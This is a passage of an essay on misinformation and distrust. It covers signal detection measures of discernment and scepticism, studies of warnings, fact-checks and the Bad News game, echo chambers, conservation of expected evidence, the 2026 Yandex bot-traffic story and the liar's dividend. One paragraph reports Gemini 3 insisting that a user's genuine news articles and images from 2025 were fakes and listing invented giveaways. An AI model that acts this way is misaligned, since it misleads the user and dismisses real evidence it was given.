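Suppose a reader accepts 70 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Their d′ is 0.524 − (−0.524), or 1.05. After a week of warnings about fake comments, the same reader accepts 55 per cent of true claims and 18 per cent of false ones. Their d′ is now 0.126 − (−0.915), or 1.04. The reader believes fewer false claims because they have raised their threshold for accepting any claim, not because they have become better at telling true from false. They now have a scepticism bias, because they reject 45 per cent of true claims and accept only 18 per cent of false ones.

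A reader who follows zero-trust reasoning accepts no unverified claim, so they avoid believing false ones but also miss the true ones. This protects readers who can't tell true claims from false ones, but it makes no use of that ability in readers who can.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses the theory to distinguish three reasons for believing something false. A person may be bad at telling true claims from false ones, accept claims too readily, or be less sceptical of claims that favour their own side. General suspicion helps only with the second problem.

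### When more suspicion helps

The table shows how often the reader in the example is right, counting both true claims they accept and false claims they reject. For comparison, it includes two people who don't judge claims.

| Share of claims that are true | Before the warnings | After the warnings | Someone who accepts everything | Someone who rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 58% | 90% | 10% |
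| 50% | 70% | 68.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 70% | 79% | 10% | 90% |

The warnings lower readers' accuracy on true claims by 15 percentage points and raise it on false ones by 12. They therefore improve overall accuracy only where fewer than about 44 per cent of claims are true. The same warnings can help someone who mostly reads offers of miracle cures and harm someone who mostly reads a moderated repair forum.

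Accuracy gives equal weight to believing a false claim and rejecting a true one, though one mistake is often worse than the other. If 90 out of 100 claims are true, the stricter reader rejects 13 or 14 more true claims and believes about one fewer false claim. The extra strictness is worthwhile only if believing a false claim does more than eleven times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That might be so for a claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, but it is hard to see how it could be for the claim about the library ramp.

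The reader's verdicts also change in value as evidence. Before the warnings, the reader was 2.3 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. Afterwards they were 3.1 times as likely, so their acceptance is now stronger evidence that a claim is true. But their rejection is weaker evidence that a claim is false, because they used to be 2.3 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one and are now only 1.8 times as likely. Where nine claims in ten are true, 83 per cent of the claims this reader now rejects are true.

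### How suspicious people are

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 67 research articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news items. About a third of the participants were in the United States and just over half were in Europe. Most experiments used headlines, often formatted to look like Facebook posts, and took the false ones from fact-checking sites.

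People were fairly good at telling true news from false. They rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in the same direction. In the 22 articles with data on individual answers, about 80 per cent of participants rated true items above false ones on average.

They also found a much smaller effect, a scepticism bias of 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), participants rated false news 0.36 and true news 0.60 on average, so they were off by 0.36 on false news and 0.40 on true news. About a third of the estimates showed no such bias or the opposite one, and 35 per cent of individuals erred towards belief.

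Participants distinguished true news from false about equally well whether or not it suited their side politically, but they set a higher threshold for believing news that didn't. Their scepticism bias was 0.58 for news that went against their side and −0.20 for news that favoured it. The negative score would mean slight credulity, but it was not reliably different from zero. People therefore seem to be too sceptical mainly of claims they dislike.

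In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) applied signal detection theory directly to 256,337 judgements from 31 American experiments. They found similar discernment (1.19) but no overall bias towards answering "true" or "false". Participants correctly judged 68.5 per cent of the true headlines and 67.2 per cent of the false ones, much like the reader in the example before the warnings. Individual experiments varied widely, with some leaning towards "true" and others towards "false".

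Pfänder and Altay found a scepticism bias and Sultan and colleagues did not, which may be because the two analyses recorded answers differently. Sultan and colleagues treated each answer as a verdict of true or false. Pfänder and Altay mostly had average ratings, in which a lukewarm answer about a true story counts as a partial error. In their data, the bias was about 0.5 in studies with four-point scales and about 0.2 in studies with yes-or-no answers. So some of what they measured is hesitation about true news rather than rejection of it. Sultan and colleagues used only American participants, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since Pfänder and Altay found about as much scepticism in the United States as elsewhere.

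The two analyses agree about politics. Sultan and colleagues also found that people were more inclined to call a headline true when it suited their side, with no reliable effect on discernment. This partisan shift was somewhat larger among people who did well on a test of analytical thinking, although those people had much better discernment overall. (The researchers advise caution about that last result, because the effect is modest and some large studies have not found it.)

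Being readier to doubt headlines does not necessarily make people better at telling true ones from false ones. When a headline offended people's politics, they became readier to answer "false" but no more accurate. Older participants and good analytical thinkers were both more accurate and readier to answer "false", which helps explain why people recommend suspicion as a skill, but their suspicion may not be what made them accurate.

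### Warnings, fact-checks and tips

Most advice about misinformation tries to make people doubt false claims, and for years many researchers measured only whether it did. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues also measured whether people doubted true claims, in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024). They tested 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale. A control group rated the same statements.

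There were six kinds of post. Two were fact-checks, one that stressed who had made a false claim and one that stressed the claim itself. Two gave tips, one on spotting fake news and one on spotting bias. The last two were news reports about misinformation, one with and one without a note that it is less common than people think. The table gives the results for the United States.

| Type of post | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
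|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stressed the speaker | Fell by 0.35 points | Fell by 0.11 |
| Fact-check that stressed the claim | Fell by 0.37 | No reliable change |
| Tips on spotting fake news | Fell by 0.14 | No reliable change |
| Tips on spotting bias | No reliable change | Fell by 0.10 |
| News report about misinformation | Fell by 0.14 | Fell by 0.13 |
| The same, with a note on how common it is | Fell by 0.27 | Fell by 0.13 |

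Only the two fact-checks improved discernment. The results were worse in Poland, where four of the six kinds of post lowered belief in true statements, only the fact-checks lowered belief in false ones, and the news report without the note worsened discernment. In Hong Kong, none of the posts reliably affected belief in true or false statements.

Hoes and colleagues say in their summary that all the interventions damaged the credibility of true information. Their figures don't fully support this, because in each country some of the posts had no detectable effect of that kind. Fact-checks that stressed the claim also did not reliably differ in effect from those that stressed the speaker, so the results don't show that only the second kind is harmful. A week later, all the effects had disappeared among the American participants, including the good ones. A single post therefore doesn't seem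 to make anyone permanently distrustful, but the experiment can't show what years of such posts might do.

(In an *Author Correction* (2024), Hoes and colleagues added funding from Facebook's parent company, Meta, to their declaration of interests. They had previously mentioned it only in the acknowledgements. Facebook has published tips on spotting fake news of the kind they tested.)

General warnings lowered trust in true headlines more than specific corrections did in another American experiment. Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, gave 1,305 people an article to read and then asked how credible they found four true headlines. People who had read either a warning that misinformation was everywhere or a piece of misinformation rated the headlines lower than a control group who had read about the restoration of a painting.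 But people who read the misinformation followed by a fact-check rated the headlines about as highly as the control group did.

A fact-check identifies a specific false claim, so a reader can stop believing it without doubting other claims. Someone who hears only that misinformation is everywhere doesn't know which claims are false, and can respond only by doubting more of what they read. This fits the truth-default theory described earlier, in which people presume honesty until something triggers suspicion. A general warning can trigger suspicion without directing it at any particular claim.

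Because van der Meer and colleagues showed no false headlines, they couldn't tell whether the warning had also affected discernment. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, showed 1,105 Americans both true and false headlines. Their warnings had no overall effect on discernment, although the effects on belief depended on how much people already trusted the media. A warning that suits readers who believe nearly everything may be bad for distrustful readers.

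Advice can also tell readers what to believe. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes reported in 2024 that tips promoting reliable news improved discernment and raised trust in traditional media. Van der Meer and colleagues cite estimates that false information makes up less than 1 per cent of people's news diets. If one item in a hundred is false, persuading someone to accept an extra 1 per cent of true items improves their accuracy 99 times as much as persuading them to reject an extra 1 per cent of false ones. This calculation again treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but one false belief about a medicine can do more harm than disbelieving a great many true news stories.

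### A game about fake news

The longest argument over these side effects concerns Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players try to win followers by spreading misinformation, and learn six techniques for doing so, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonating people through fake accounts. The designers compare the game to a vaccine, because a weak dose of manipulation is supposed to build resistance to stronger ones. Early studies found that people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing.

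Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Where the true and false items were comparable, players became more likely to call both kinds false but no better at telling them apart.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion with new data. Four teams of psychology students tested 353 undergraduates, who rated simulated tweets before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51, and discernment didn't improve.

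Earlier researchers could miss this even if they tested true items, because many of them measured discernment by subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) argue that this difference also depends on where people put their thresholds. Take a credulous reader who accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 59 per cent of false ones, a gap of 31 points. If a game merely makes this reader more suspicious, they may end up accepting 70 and 30 per cent. The gap has grown to 40 points, but d′ is 1.05 both times. (Hoes and colleagues also used subtraction, so their finding that fact-checks improved discernment needs some caution.)

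One recommended measure of discernment uses every possible threshold. For each point on the rating scale, the researcher counts how many true items (hits) and false items (false alarms) a participant rated at least that high, then plots hits against false alarms. The further the curve bows above the diagonal, the better the participant's discernment. Raising the threshold only moves the participant along the same curve, so it doesn't change their measured discernment.

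The game's supporters have since replied using the same theory and much more data. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos consistently improved discernment. They add that such training can spread "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust" (quoted by Stafford in *Helping people spot misinformation*).

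One of these researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped to develop Bad News, and Higham's group has published several papers against it, so both sides already had a position. They could both be right about discernment if the games improve it slightly. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, list the results of earlier experiments with the game, and most of the gains in discernment were below 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment with a few hundred people could easily miss an effect that small, but a combined analysis of 37,025 people would detect it.

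One experiment on the list found a large gain, of 0.45 standard deviations, among 1,002 people in India. But everyone rated one set of headlines before playing and a different set afterwards, so the gain may have arisen because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the sets in the opposite order. Across both orders, neither discernment nor suspicion reliably changed. Participants who saw the sets in the original order became more suspicious but no more discerning. So the choice of headlines can make suspicion, as well as discernment, appear to change.

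The disagreement over suspicion is harder to settle. Several of the experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list show a clear rise in suspicion, up to 0.4 standard deviations in the larger ones, but Simchon and colleagues find no such bias overall. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, tests a remedy that both sides could probably accept. In one of its experiments, with 2,558 people, those who only played Bad News became more suspicious by 0.35 standard deviations and no more discerning. Those who also did exercises with feedback became more suspicious by only 0.16, and their discernment improved by a tiny 0.06. Practice seems to work better when people find out which of their doubts were mistaken, but readers of comment sections seldom get that feedback.

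### When the label is "AI"

A label can make people less willing to believe one kind of content. Altay and Gilardi reported in 2023 that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. They attributed this to people assuming that AI had done the whole job. Readers may react differently now that many use chatbots, but the mistake is natural because "AI-generated" can describe an invented story or a true one that a reporter asked a chatbot to shorten.

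An AI label is evidence against a claim only if AI-written claims are more often false than other claims in the same place, and even then it may be weak evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of the unlabelled claims on a site are false and 20 per cent of the labelled ones are. The label then justifies a little more doubt, but a reader who rejects every labelled claim will be wrong four times out of five.

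Labels from detection software have a further problem where AI text is rare, because most of the comments the software flags may be written by people, as in the earlier example. The extra doubt would then fall mainly on human commenters.

### From headlines to comments

All this evidence comes from tests, and suspicion may be the right response to a test. Almost all the experiments that Sultan and colleagues analysed used equal numbers of true and false headlines. A participant who notices this has good reason to be warier than they are at home. Graham and colleagues used three false tweets for every true one, and accept that this may have justified participants' initial distrust. On such a test, the reader in the example would improve from 70 to 75 per cent by becoming more suspicious. The new threshold would be a mistake only if the reader kept it for their usual reading.

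The choice of false items matters even more. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already causing trouble, and these may be unusually easy to recognise as false. Pfänder and Altay found three papers that instead collected fresh headlines from news sites automatically and had people judge them soon after publication. The 10,170 participants, all American, showed less discernment than average and erred towards belief. Together with Sultan and colleagues' result, this refutes the general claim that people are too sceptical of the news, though they may be too sceptical of some of it and too trusting of the rest.

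Many of the rating scales also have no "I don't know" option, so they can't separate suspended judgement from disbelief. On the four-point scale that Hoes and colleagues used, someone who wanted to suspend judgement about a true statement had to rate it as accurate or inaccurate to some degree. Some of the drop in belief in true statements may therefore be suspended judgement, which is a smaller error than disbelief and sometimes not an error.

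Finally, headlines differ from comments in that readers can often recognise the outlet behind a headline. Sultan and colleagues found better discernment in experiments that displayed the source, though Pfänder and Altay found no reliable difference. The simulated tweets in Graham and colleagues' experiment come closest to comments, but their readers were students who knew they were taking part in research. None of these experiments measured how well people judge a stranger's short comment under a local news story. People would probably do worse than with headlines, because they have much less information to judge by.

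Readers who are bad at telling true comments from false ones may have reason to be more suspicious. The worse they are at it, the more their best threshold for believing a comment depends on how many comments are true. A reader who can't tell them apart at all should reject everything in a thread where most claims are false and accept everything in a thread where most are true. But this reader needs a rough idea of what proportion of the claims are true, and knowing the share of fake accounts or AI-written text doesn't provide that.

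These objections don't affect the distinction between discernment and suspicion, which is arithmetic. The political result also holds up well, since two analyses that reached different conclusions about scepticism in general both found that people set a higher threshold for believing claims that don't suit them. In at least two countries, general talk about misinformation made people briefly less willing to believe true claims.

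## When distrust stops responding to evidence

The reader in the last section doubted too many true claims, but a good enough reason could still change their mind. Some suspicious people are harder to persuade because they have an explanation ready for anything that might show they are wrong, usually that someone they distrust is behind it.

### Where a claim comes from

The genetic fallacy is rejecting or accepting a claim because of its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Suppose a commenter under the high-street article links to page 14 of the council's study, which gives the four-minute delay to ambulances. Someone replies that the commenter works for the car-park company, so the figure must be rubbish. The job is a good reason not to take the commenter's word about the closure, but it has no bearing on the figure, which comes from the study and which readers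 can check there.

Poisoning the well means discrediting people before they speak, so that the audience will dismiss whatever they say. John Henry Newman, the Victorian convert to Catholicism, used the phrase in 1864 after the novelist Charles Kingsley had accused him of caring little for truth. Newman complained that readers would now mistrust every reply he made. Online, the first comment on a post about a council closure might read "Watch the council's staff turn up to defend this." The next person to support the closure may be a retired postman, but some readers will already have decided that he works for the council.

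Readers can reasonably doubt a claim because of who made it if they are relying on that person's word and the person would probably say it whether or not it was true. If a car-park employee writes, without a link, that an ambulance sat outside the bakery for ten minutes, the writer's job is a strong reason to discount the claim, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

Warning people about a source in advance can also be legitimate if the warning is about something the source has done. "This account has posted the same paragraph in three other towns" applies to one account, and readers can check it. The remark about council staff applies to everyone who might disagree, including people its author has never heard of.

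### Checking only one side

Selective scepticism means holding claims one dislikes to a stricter standard than claims one likes. Suppose a tenth of the accounts on each side of the high-street argument are fake. An opponent of the closure looks up thirty supporters, correctly identifies three fakes and posts the screenshots. But the opponent never looked up anyone on their own side, where thirty checks would have found about three more, so the screenshots don't show that supporters are more likely to be fake.

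Peter Ditto and David Lopez observed similar behaviour in 1992. They told students that a strip of paper dipped in saliva would test for an enzyme deficiency. The paper never changed colour. They had told some students that this meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they were at risk. The students who got bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it.

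Extra scrutiny is sometimes justified, because an improbable claim needs better evidence than a probable one. But people also tend to find a claim improbable when they dislike it, as the experiments on political headlines suggest. Charles Lord and colleagues found a partial remedy in 1984, using studies of the death penalty. Telling participants to be fair didn't reduce their bias, but it helped to have them ask whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had pointed the other way.

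### When every outcome confirms the theory

Good enough evidence can still change a selective sceptic's mind, but it cannot persuade someone who treats every outcome as support for their theory. For example, a resident convinced that the car-park company is manipulating the thread might attribute hostile comments to the company, and then claim that it also planted the supportive ones to make the thread look real.

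A short piece of probability shows why this cannot be rational. Let H be the claim that the company is manipulating the thread, and E the discovery that most of the comments are hostile. Then:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The left side is the resident's confidence before looking. The right side is the average of the two confidence levels the resident might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Yudkowsky called this rule conservation of expected evidence in a 2007 essay. An average can't be lower than all the numbers in it, so if one outcome would raise the resident's confidence, the other must lower it.

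Suppose the resident's estimate starts at 40 per cent, and they think there is a 70 per cent chance that the comments will be mostly hostile. If mostly hostile comments would raise the estimate to 50 per cent, mostly supportive ones must lower it to about 17. A resident who instead expects to be at 50 per cent after hostile comments and 60 after supportive ones expects to be at 53 on average, so their estimate should already be 53 rather than 40.

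Likelihood ratios give the same result. The probabilities of a hostile thread and a supportive one add up to 1, whether or not the company is manipulating the thread. So if manipulation makes a hostile thread more probable, it makes a supportive one less probable by the same amount. In the example, the ratio is 1.5 for the hostile thread and 0.3 for the supportive one.

The rule also limits how much anyone can learn from seeing what they expected. A resident who starts at 40 per cent and is 95 per cent sure that the thread will be hostile can't go above about 42 per cent after finding that it is hostile.

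Agreement and disagreement can both be signs of manipulation only if a third outcome would count against it. As the arithmetic on unanimous comments showed, a thread in which everyone agrees can be suspicious whichever side they take. Suppose the resident gives a 30 per cent chance to a unanimously hostile thread, 10 per cent to a unanimously supportive one and 60 per cent to a mixed one. Either kind of unanimity could raise the resident's suspicion from 40 per cent to 55, as long as a mixed thread would lower it to 30. So it is fair to ask the resident what the thread would have had to look like for the company to seem innocent.

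The resident might answer that a competent manipulator leaves no traces. That is reasonable, and it means that finding none is only weak evidence of honesty. But finding none still can't be evidence of manipulation unless finding traces would have been evidence of honesty.

Yudkowsky illustrates the error with testimony that Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, gave to a congressional committee in 1942. Warren called the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting for a planned moment. Actual sabotage would surely have made him suspicious too. Months without sabotage were more probable if there was no plot than if there was one, so they should have reduced his suspicion, at least a little. The government interned about 120,000 people that year.

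### Distrust that a group teaches

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of group that can leave their members badly informed. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear other relevant voices, perhaps because they follow only friends who all think alike. This can happen without anyone intending it. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders every day, but they have learned not to trust them. To belong, a person must accept certain core beliefs, including beliefs that explain why outsiders are dishonest or corrupt.

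Criticism can strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose the administrator of a Facebook group against the closure warns members that the local newspaper, which is "in the council's pocket", will soon attack them. The newspaper then reports that the group has misquoted the ambulance study. Members see a prediction come true and trust the administrator more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this kind of advance warning evidential preemption. But a newspaper would correct a misquotation whether or not the council controlled it, so the article is little or no evidence of corruption. Members who count it as such are ignoring what it reports about the study.

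Nguyen thinks people in a bubble may only need to hear what they have been missing, but people in an echo chamber first have to regain trust in outsiders, and more facts from those outsiders won't achieve that. He discusses Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family. At college, a Jewish student invited Black to regular Shabbat dinners. Over a couple of years of these dinners, Black came to trust people the movement had taught its members to despise, and eventually left white nationalism.

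Jennifer Lackey objects that the problem with echo chambers is the content they repeat. Doctors who were trained to ignore research funded by tobacco companies also distrust a group of outsiders in advance, and nobody thinks they should stop. Her objection seems right but incomplete. We can't tell from the structure Nguyen describes whether distrust is deserved; we have to look at what the outsiders have done. The doctors can point to decades of misleading research, while the Facebook group has only its administrator's word. But Nguyen can reply that the structure still matters, because it stops members from finding out when their group is wrong.

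Another objection is that few people live in such isolation. Andrew Guess and colleagues concluded in a 2018 review that most Americans get their news from a fairly mixed set of sources. Nguyen replies that such studies test for bubbles, since they record what people see rather than what they believe. A member of an echo chamber may read hostile newspapers every day without believing them.

### Evidence within easy reach

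Mona Simion's *Resistance to Evidence* (2024) offers a test for whether members of an echo chamber are irrational when they follow the best guidance they have. The test doesn't depend on how things seem to them. She holds that the function of the systems people use to form beliefs is to produce knowledge, much as the function of lungs is to take in oxygen. Lungs that take in none from a room full of air are malfunctioning. Similarly, a person who fails to take up easily available evidence is resisting it, however consistent their other beliefs are.

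On this account, a person can be at fault for not believing something. A resident who reads page 14 of the council's study and forms no view about ambulances because "they would say that" has failed in the same way as someone who believes something false. This is a problem for zero-trust reasoning, which treats suspending judgement as always safe.

Critics can question whether Simion has identified the right function. Sperber and colleagues think that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. If so, a partisan who dismisses an opponent's evidence might be reasoning exactly as people evolved to. Simion could answer that a faculty can have more than one function and still malfunction when it fails at one of them, as lungs would if they let someone shout but not breathe.

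Deciding what counts as available evidence is harder, because misleading evidence counts too. If everyone a resident has good reason to trust says that the council falsifies its studies, the resident has some reason to doubt page 14, and rejecting it may be a response to the evidence as a whole. From the outside, this resident looks the same as one who is simply resisting the evidence. Telling them apart would require knowing how each came to distrust the council and whether confirmation from someone they trust would change their mind.

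A language model can fail in a similar way. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described on X how he could not get Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, to accept that the year was 2025. He gave it news articles, images and search results from that year, but its replies called them fakes and listed supposed giveaways in the images. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool, and once he turned it on, the model accepted the date. This is one person's account of one conversation, but it illustrates the problem with assuming forgery, which can explain away any document.

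### Honest people who stop listening

Distrust can also divide a group that contains no liars. *Scientific Polarization* (Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall, 2018) simulates a community choosing between two treatments. Everyone knows the old one works half the time, but nobody knows at the start that the new one is slightly better. Members who think the new treatment is probably better keep trying it and share their results with everyone. Those who think it is probably worse stay with the old one, so they learn nothing about the new one from their own results.

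When all the members trust each other, they end up agreeing, usually on the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall then made each member give less weight to results from people whose beliefs were further from their own. If d is the distance between two people's confidence and m is a number that sets how strong the mistrust is, the listener's confidence that a reported result is real becomes:

1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

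Here p is the probability the listener gave that result before hearing about it. The listener accepts the report completely when d × m is 0 and doesn't change their belief when it reaches 1.

Suppose a doctor is 30 per cent confident in the new treatment and hears of a result that is twice as probable if the treatment is better (60 per cent against 30). If she trusted the report fully, her confidence would rise to 46 per cent. With m set at 2, it would rise to only 36 per cent if the report came from a colleague who is 60 per cent confident, and would stay at 30 per cent if it came from one who is 90 per cent confident.

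The people who test the treatment most see it succeed and become more confident in it, so the doubters listen to them less and less. The doubters don't test it themselves, so they get no other evidence that could change their minds. If m is 1 or less, everybody keeps at least a little influence on everybody else, and the community eventually agrees. If m is above 1, the community can split permanently into people who know which treatment is better and people who are no longer influenced by their evidence. Stronger mistrust makes this split more common and leaves fewer members knowing which treatment is better.

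One objection is that the model leaves out every reason for mistrust. All its members are honest and equally competent, so ignoring any of them can only do harm. In a community where a drug company had planted some of the enthusiasts, a doctor who discounted extreme enthusiasm might do better than one who believed everyone. The members also judge each other only by agreement on this one question, whereas real doctors know which colleagues have been right before. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much distrust is justified. But it does show that a lasting split can arise without manipulation, so a reader who sees two camps ignoring each other online can't infer that somebody set them against each other.

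### The bots that seemed to go silent

In October 2026, many people who worry about online manipulation spread an unverified claim about it. Ukrainian drones had hit three data centres owned by Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a web page that tracked the story, dates the strikes to the night of 7 October in Sasovo, 9 October in Kaluga and 11 October in Vladimir. The damage affected more than 80 of Yandex's cloud services, along with payments, food delivery and taxis.

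A chart then began to circulate from Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic from AS13238*, a public page about the network registered to Yandex. Cloudflare is an American company that protects websites and estimates which visits to those sites are automated. h.ua's *Удари по дата-центрах «Яндекса» різко скоротили бот-трафік* (2026) reported that bot traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4 per cent of its peak in the previous two weeks. To many people this looked like proof that Russia's propaganda accounts had run on Yandex's machines and were now silent.

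Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky told the Warsaw Security Forum that it had become easier to breathe on social media, with fewer bots and less hatred. According to h.ua, he took this as proof that Europe was not the source of the problems. *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections. *The Probably Fake Russian Troll Exodus* (Heer, 2026) lists political scientist Ian Bremmer, historian Timothy Snyder, and journalists Jamie Dupree and Josh Marshall among those who spread the story of the exodus. These people are well informed, and several have written about propaganda for years.

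The chart was genuine, but "bot" here meant software that requests web pages, as Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an analysis for the German research organisation CeMAS. Most of Yandex's bot traffic came from its search crawler, which visits websites to keep the search engine up to date. Social bots, which pose as people on platforms such as X, are different. Cloudflare can hardly measure them, because they imitate people and because it has data only from sites that use its services.

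A crawler stops when its data centre loses power, whether or not propaganda accounts are running in the same building. The chart was therefore about equally likely whether or not the bots had gone silent, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 1. The strikes might have silenced some bots, but the chart was not evidence that they had.

Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared a second, worse chart, which supposedly showed posts in support of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right German party, collapsing after the strikes. Heer points out that the title gave only "daily activity over 3 months", without specifying what was measured. Max Gilbert of the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk noticed that the graph had data up to 15 October, even though it first appeared on 11 October. Zdechovský later told a Czech news site that he should have checked it more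 thoroughly.

People who tracked the accounts themselves mostly found them still active. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, reported that Russia-linked networks had kept to their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had spread fake copies of the German newspaper Die Welt was now promoting a fake copy of a Ukrainian news agency's site. Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) reported that search crawling had stopped but that malicious bots, which also visit websites, had moved to other networks. In an analysis republished in Bulgarian as Mediapool.bg's *Ударът по "Яндекс" не спря злонамерените руски ботове* (2026), the company argued that the outage was almost no evidence that Russian influence operations had weakened.

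Two Ukrainian studies suggest the opposite. The Centre for Countering Disinformation, a government body, followed 26 topics on Ukrainian Facebook and Telegram from 6 to 12 October. *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу* reports that the Centre found messages from suspicious accounts fell by 83.6 per cent on 8 October, the day after the drones set off for Sasovo, and by 42.6 per cent on 12 October. A month later, the research group CAT-UA found that pro-Kremlin messages had declined on three of five topics on 8 and 11 October. Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, calls these indirect signs of a partial dip.

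This is better evidence than the chart, because both groups counted messages. A drop of more than four-fifths in a day is also hard to dismiss. But the centre had only two days of data before the first strike, too few to know how much the numbers normally vary. Its count was back above the 7 October level on 10 and 11 October, while Yandex was still struggling to restore its services, so either the accounts had quickly found other machines or something else had caused the drop. There was no sharp fall after the strike on Kaluga. The centre suggests this was because the damage there was only partial, which is possible, but it offered that explanation after seeing the result. And 11 October was a Sunday, when networks that follow a weekly schedule may post less anyway.

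Even if both dips were real, they concerned Ukrainian topics and, in the centre's study, Facebook and Telegram. The people who shared the chart were mostly talking about supporters of Donald Trump and the AfD on X. They also shared it before either study existed, so they would have been right only by luck.

In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, examines how the story spread. DiResta accepts that a real event and an authentic chart lay behind it, but calls it a large step from there to the disappearance of propaganda bots. Much of the apparent confirmation came from people reporting that social media felt more pleasant. Someone who has just read that the bots are gone will notice a friendly reply and forget a nasty one, and thousands of such reports after the same viral post are not independent. DiResta adds that outsiders now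 find it harder to investigate such claims because platforms have cut off access to their data. Holnburger makes the same complaint about Europe, where researchers have a legal right to request data but the procedures are slow and platforms often refuse.

Suspicious people believed the story because of confused terms and wishful thinking, according to Holnburger. In *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'*, experts told Combs (2026) that people began to "see what they wanted to see". The story appealed to people tired of hostile replies because it meant that the hostility had never come from real people. It also sounded sceptical, so those who shared it as a warning about fakes may not have noticed that it was itself an unverified claim from the internet. This is an interpretation, since nobody has surveyed the people who shared the story, but applying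 zero-trust reasoning evenly would have stopped them from passing it on.

The belief that the hostile accounts were Russian bots could easily have become impossible to disprove. A believer could have taken silence from the accounts as proof, and explained continued posting by saying that the Russians had moved the bots to other servers. Such a move was possible, and Cloudflare did see other kinds of bots move. But by conservation of expected evidence, anyone who would have counted silence as proof has to count continued posting as evidence against the belief.

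America 2.0 avoided this by listing, while the story was still spreading, what would change its low rating of the claim. This included a platform's report linking a named Russian operation to the outage, and counts of posts from known accounts compared with normal weekly variation. It also ruled out anecdotes and the Cloudflare chart in advance. On its scale, "some independent posting data" showing a drop would raise the rating from low to mixed. The Ukrainian studies come close to meeting that standard, though Ukraine's government, which is at war with Russia, is not an independent judge of whether its strikes worked.

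In *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes on Yandex*, Heer (2026) worries that people who blame foreign campaigns for everything unpleasant online will, in the longer term, find it harder to deal with the platforms that reward abuse and with the many abusive users who are "our neighbours right here at home". These people make the same mistake about a whole platform that others make when they assume a one-sided thread is fake.

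### Real evidence that people call fake

People with something to hide can also exploit a suspicious public. In a 2019 article on deepfakes, which are realistic but false recordings made with AI, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that as more people learn such recordings exist, a politician caught on a genuine one can more plausibly call it a fake. They named this advantage the liar's dividend. Teaching the public about deepfakes more effectively therefore also increases the liar's dividend.

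In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-generated and that nobody had been there. Thousands of people had been there, and many of them, along with several news organisations, had their own pictures and videos. A single photograph of unknown origin might well be fake, but to fake this crowd, someone would have had to forge consistent images from dozens of unconnected phones and cameras.

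In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such claims work. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals. Some participants then read a fictional response in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another tried to rally supporters by blaming the politician's opponents.

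Both versions of the claim that the scandal was fake raised support for the politician across party lines, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They were effective against written reports but made little difference when participants saw the scandal on video, which is surprising because the idea began with deepfakes. Participants' general trust in the media didn't fall.

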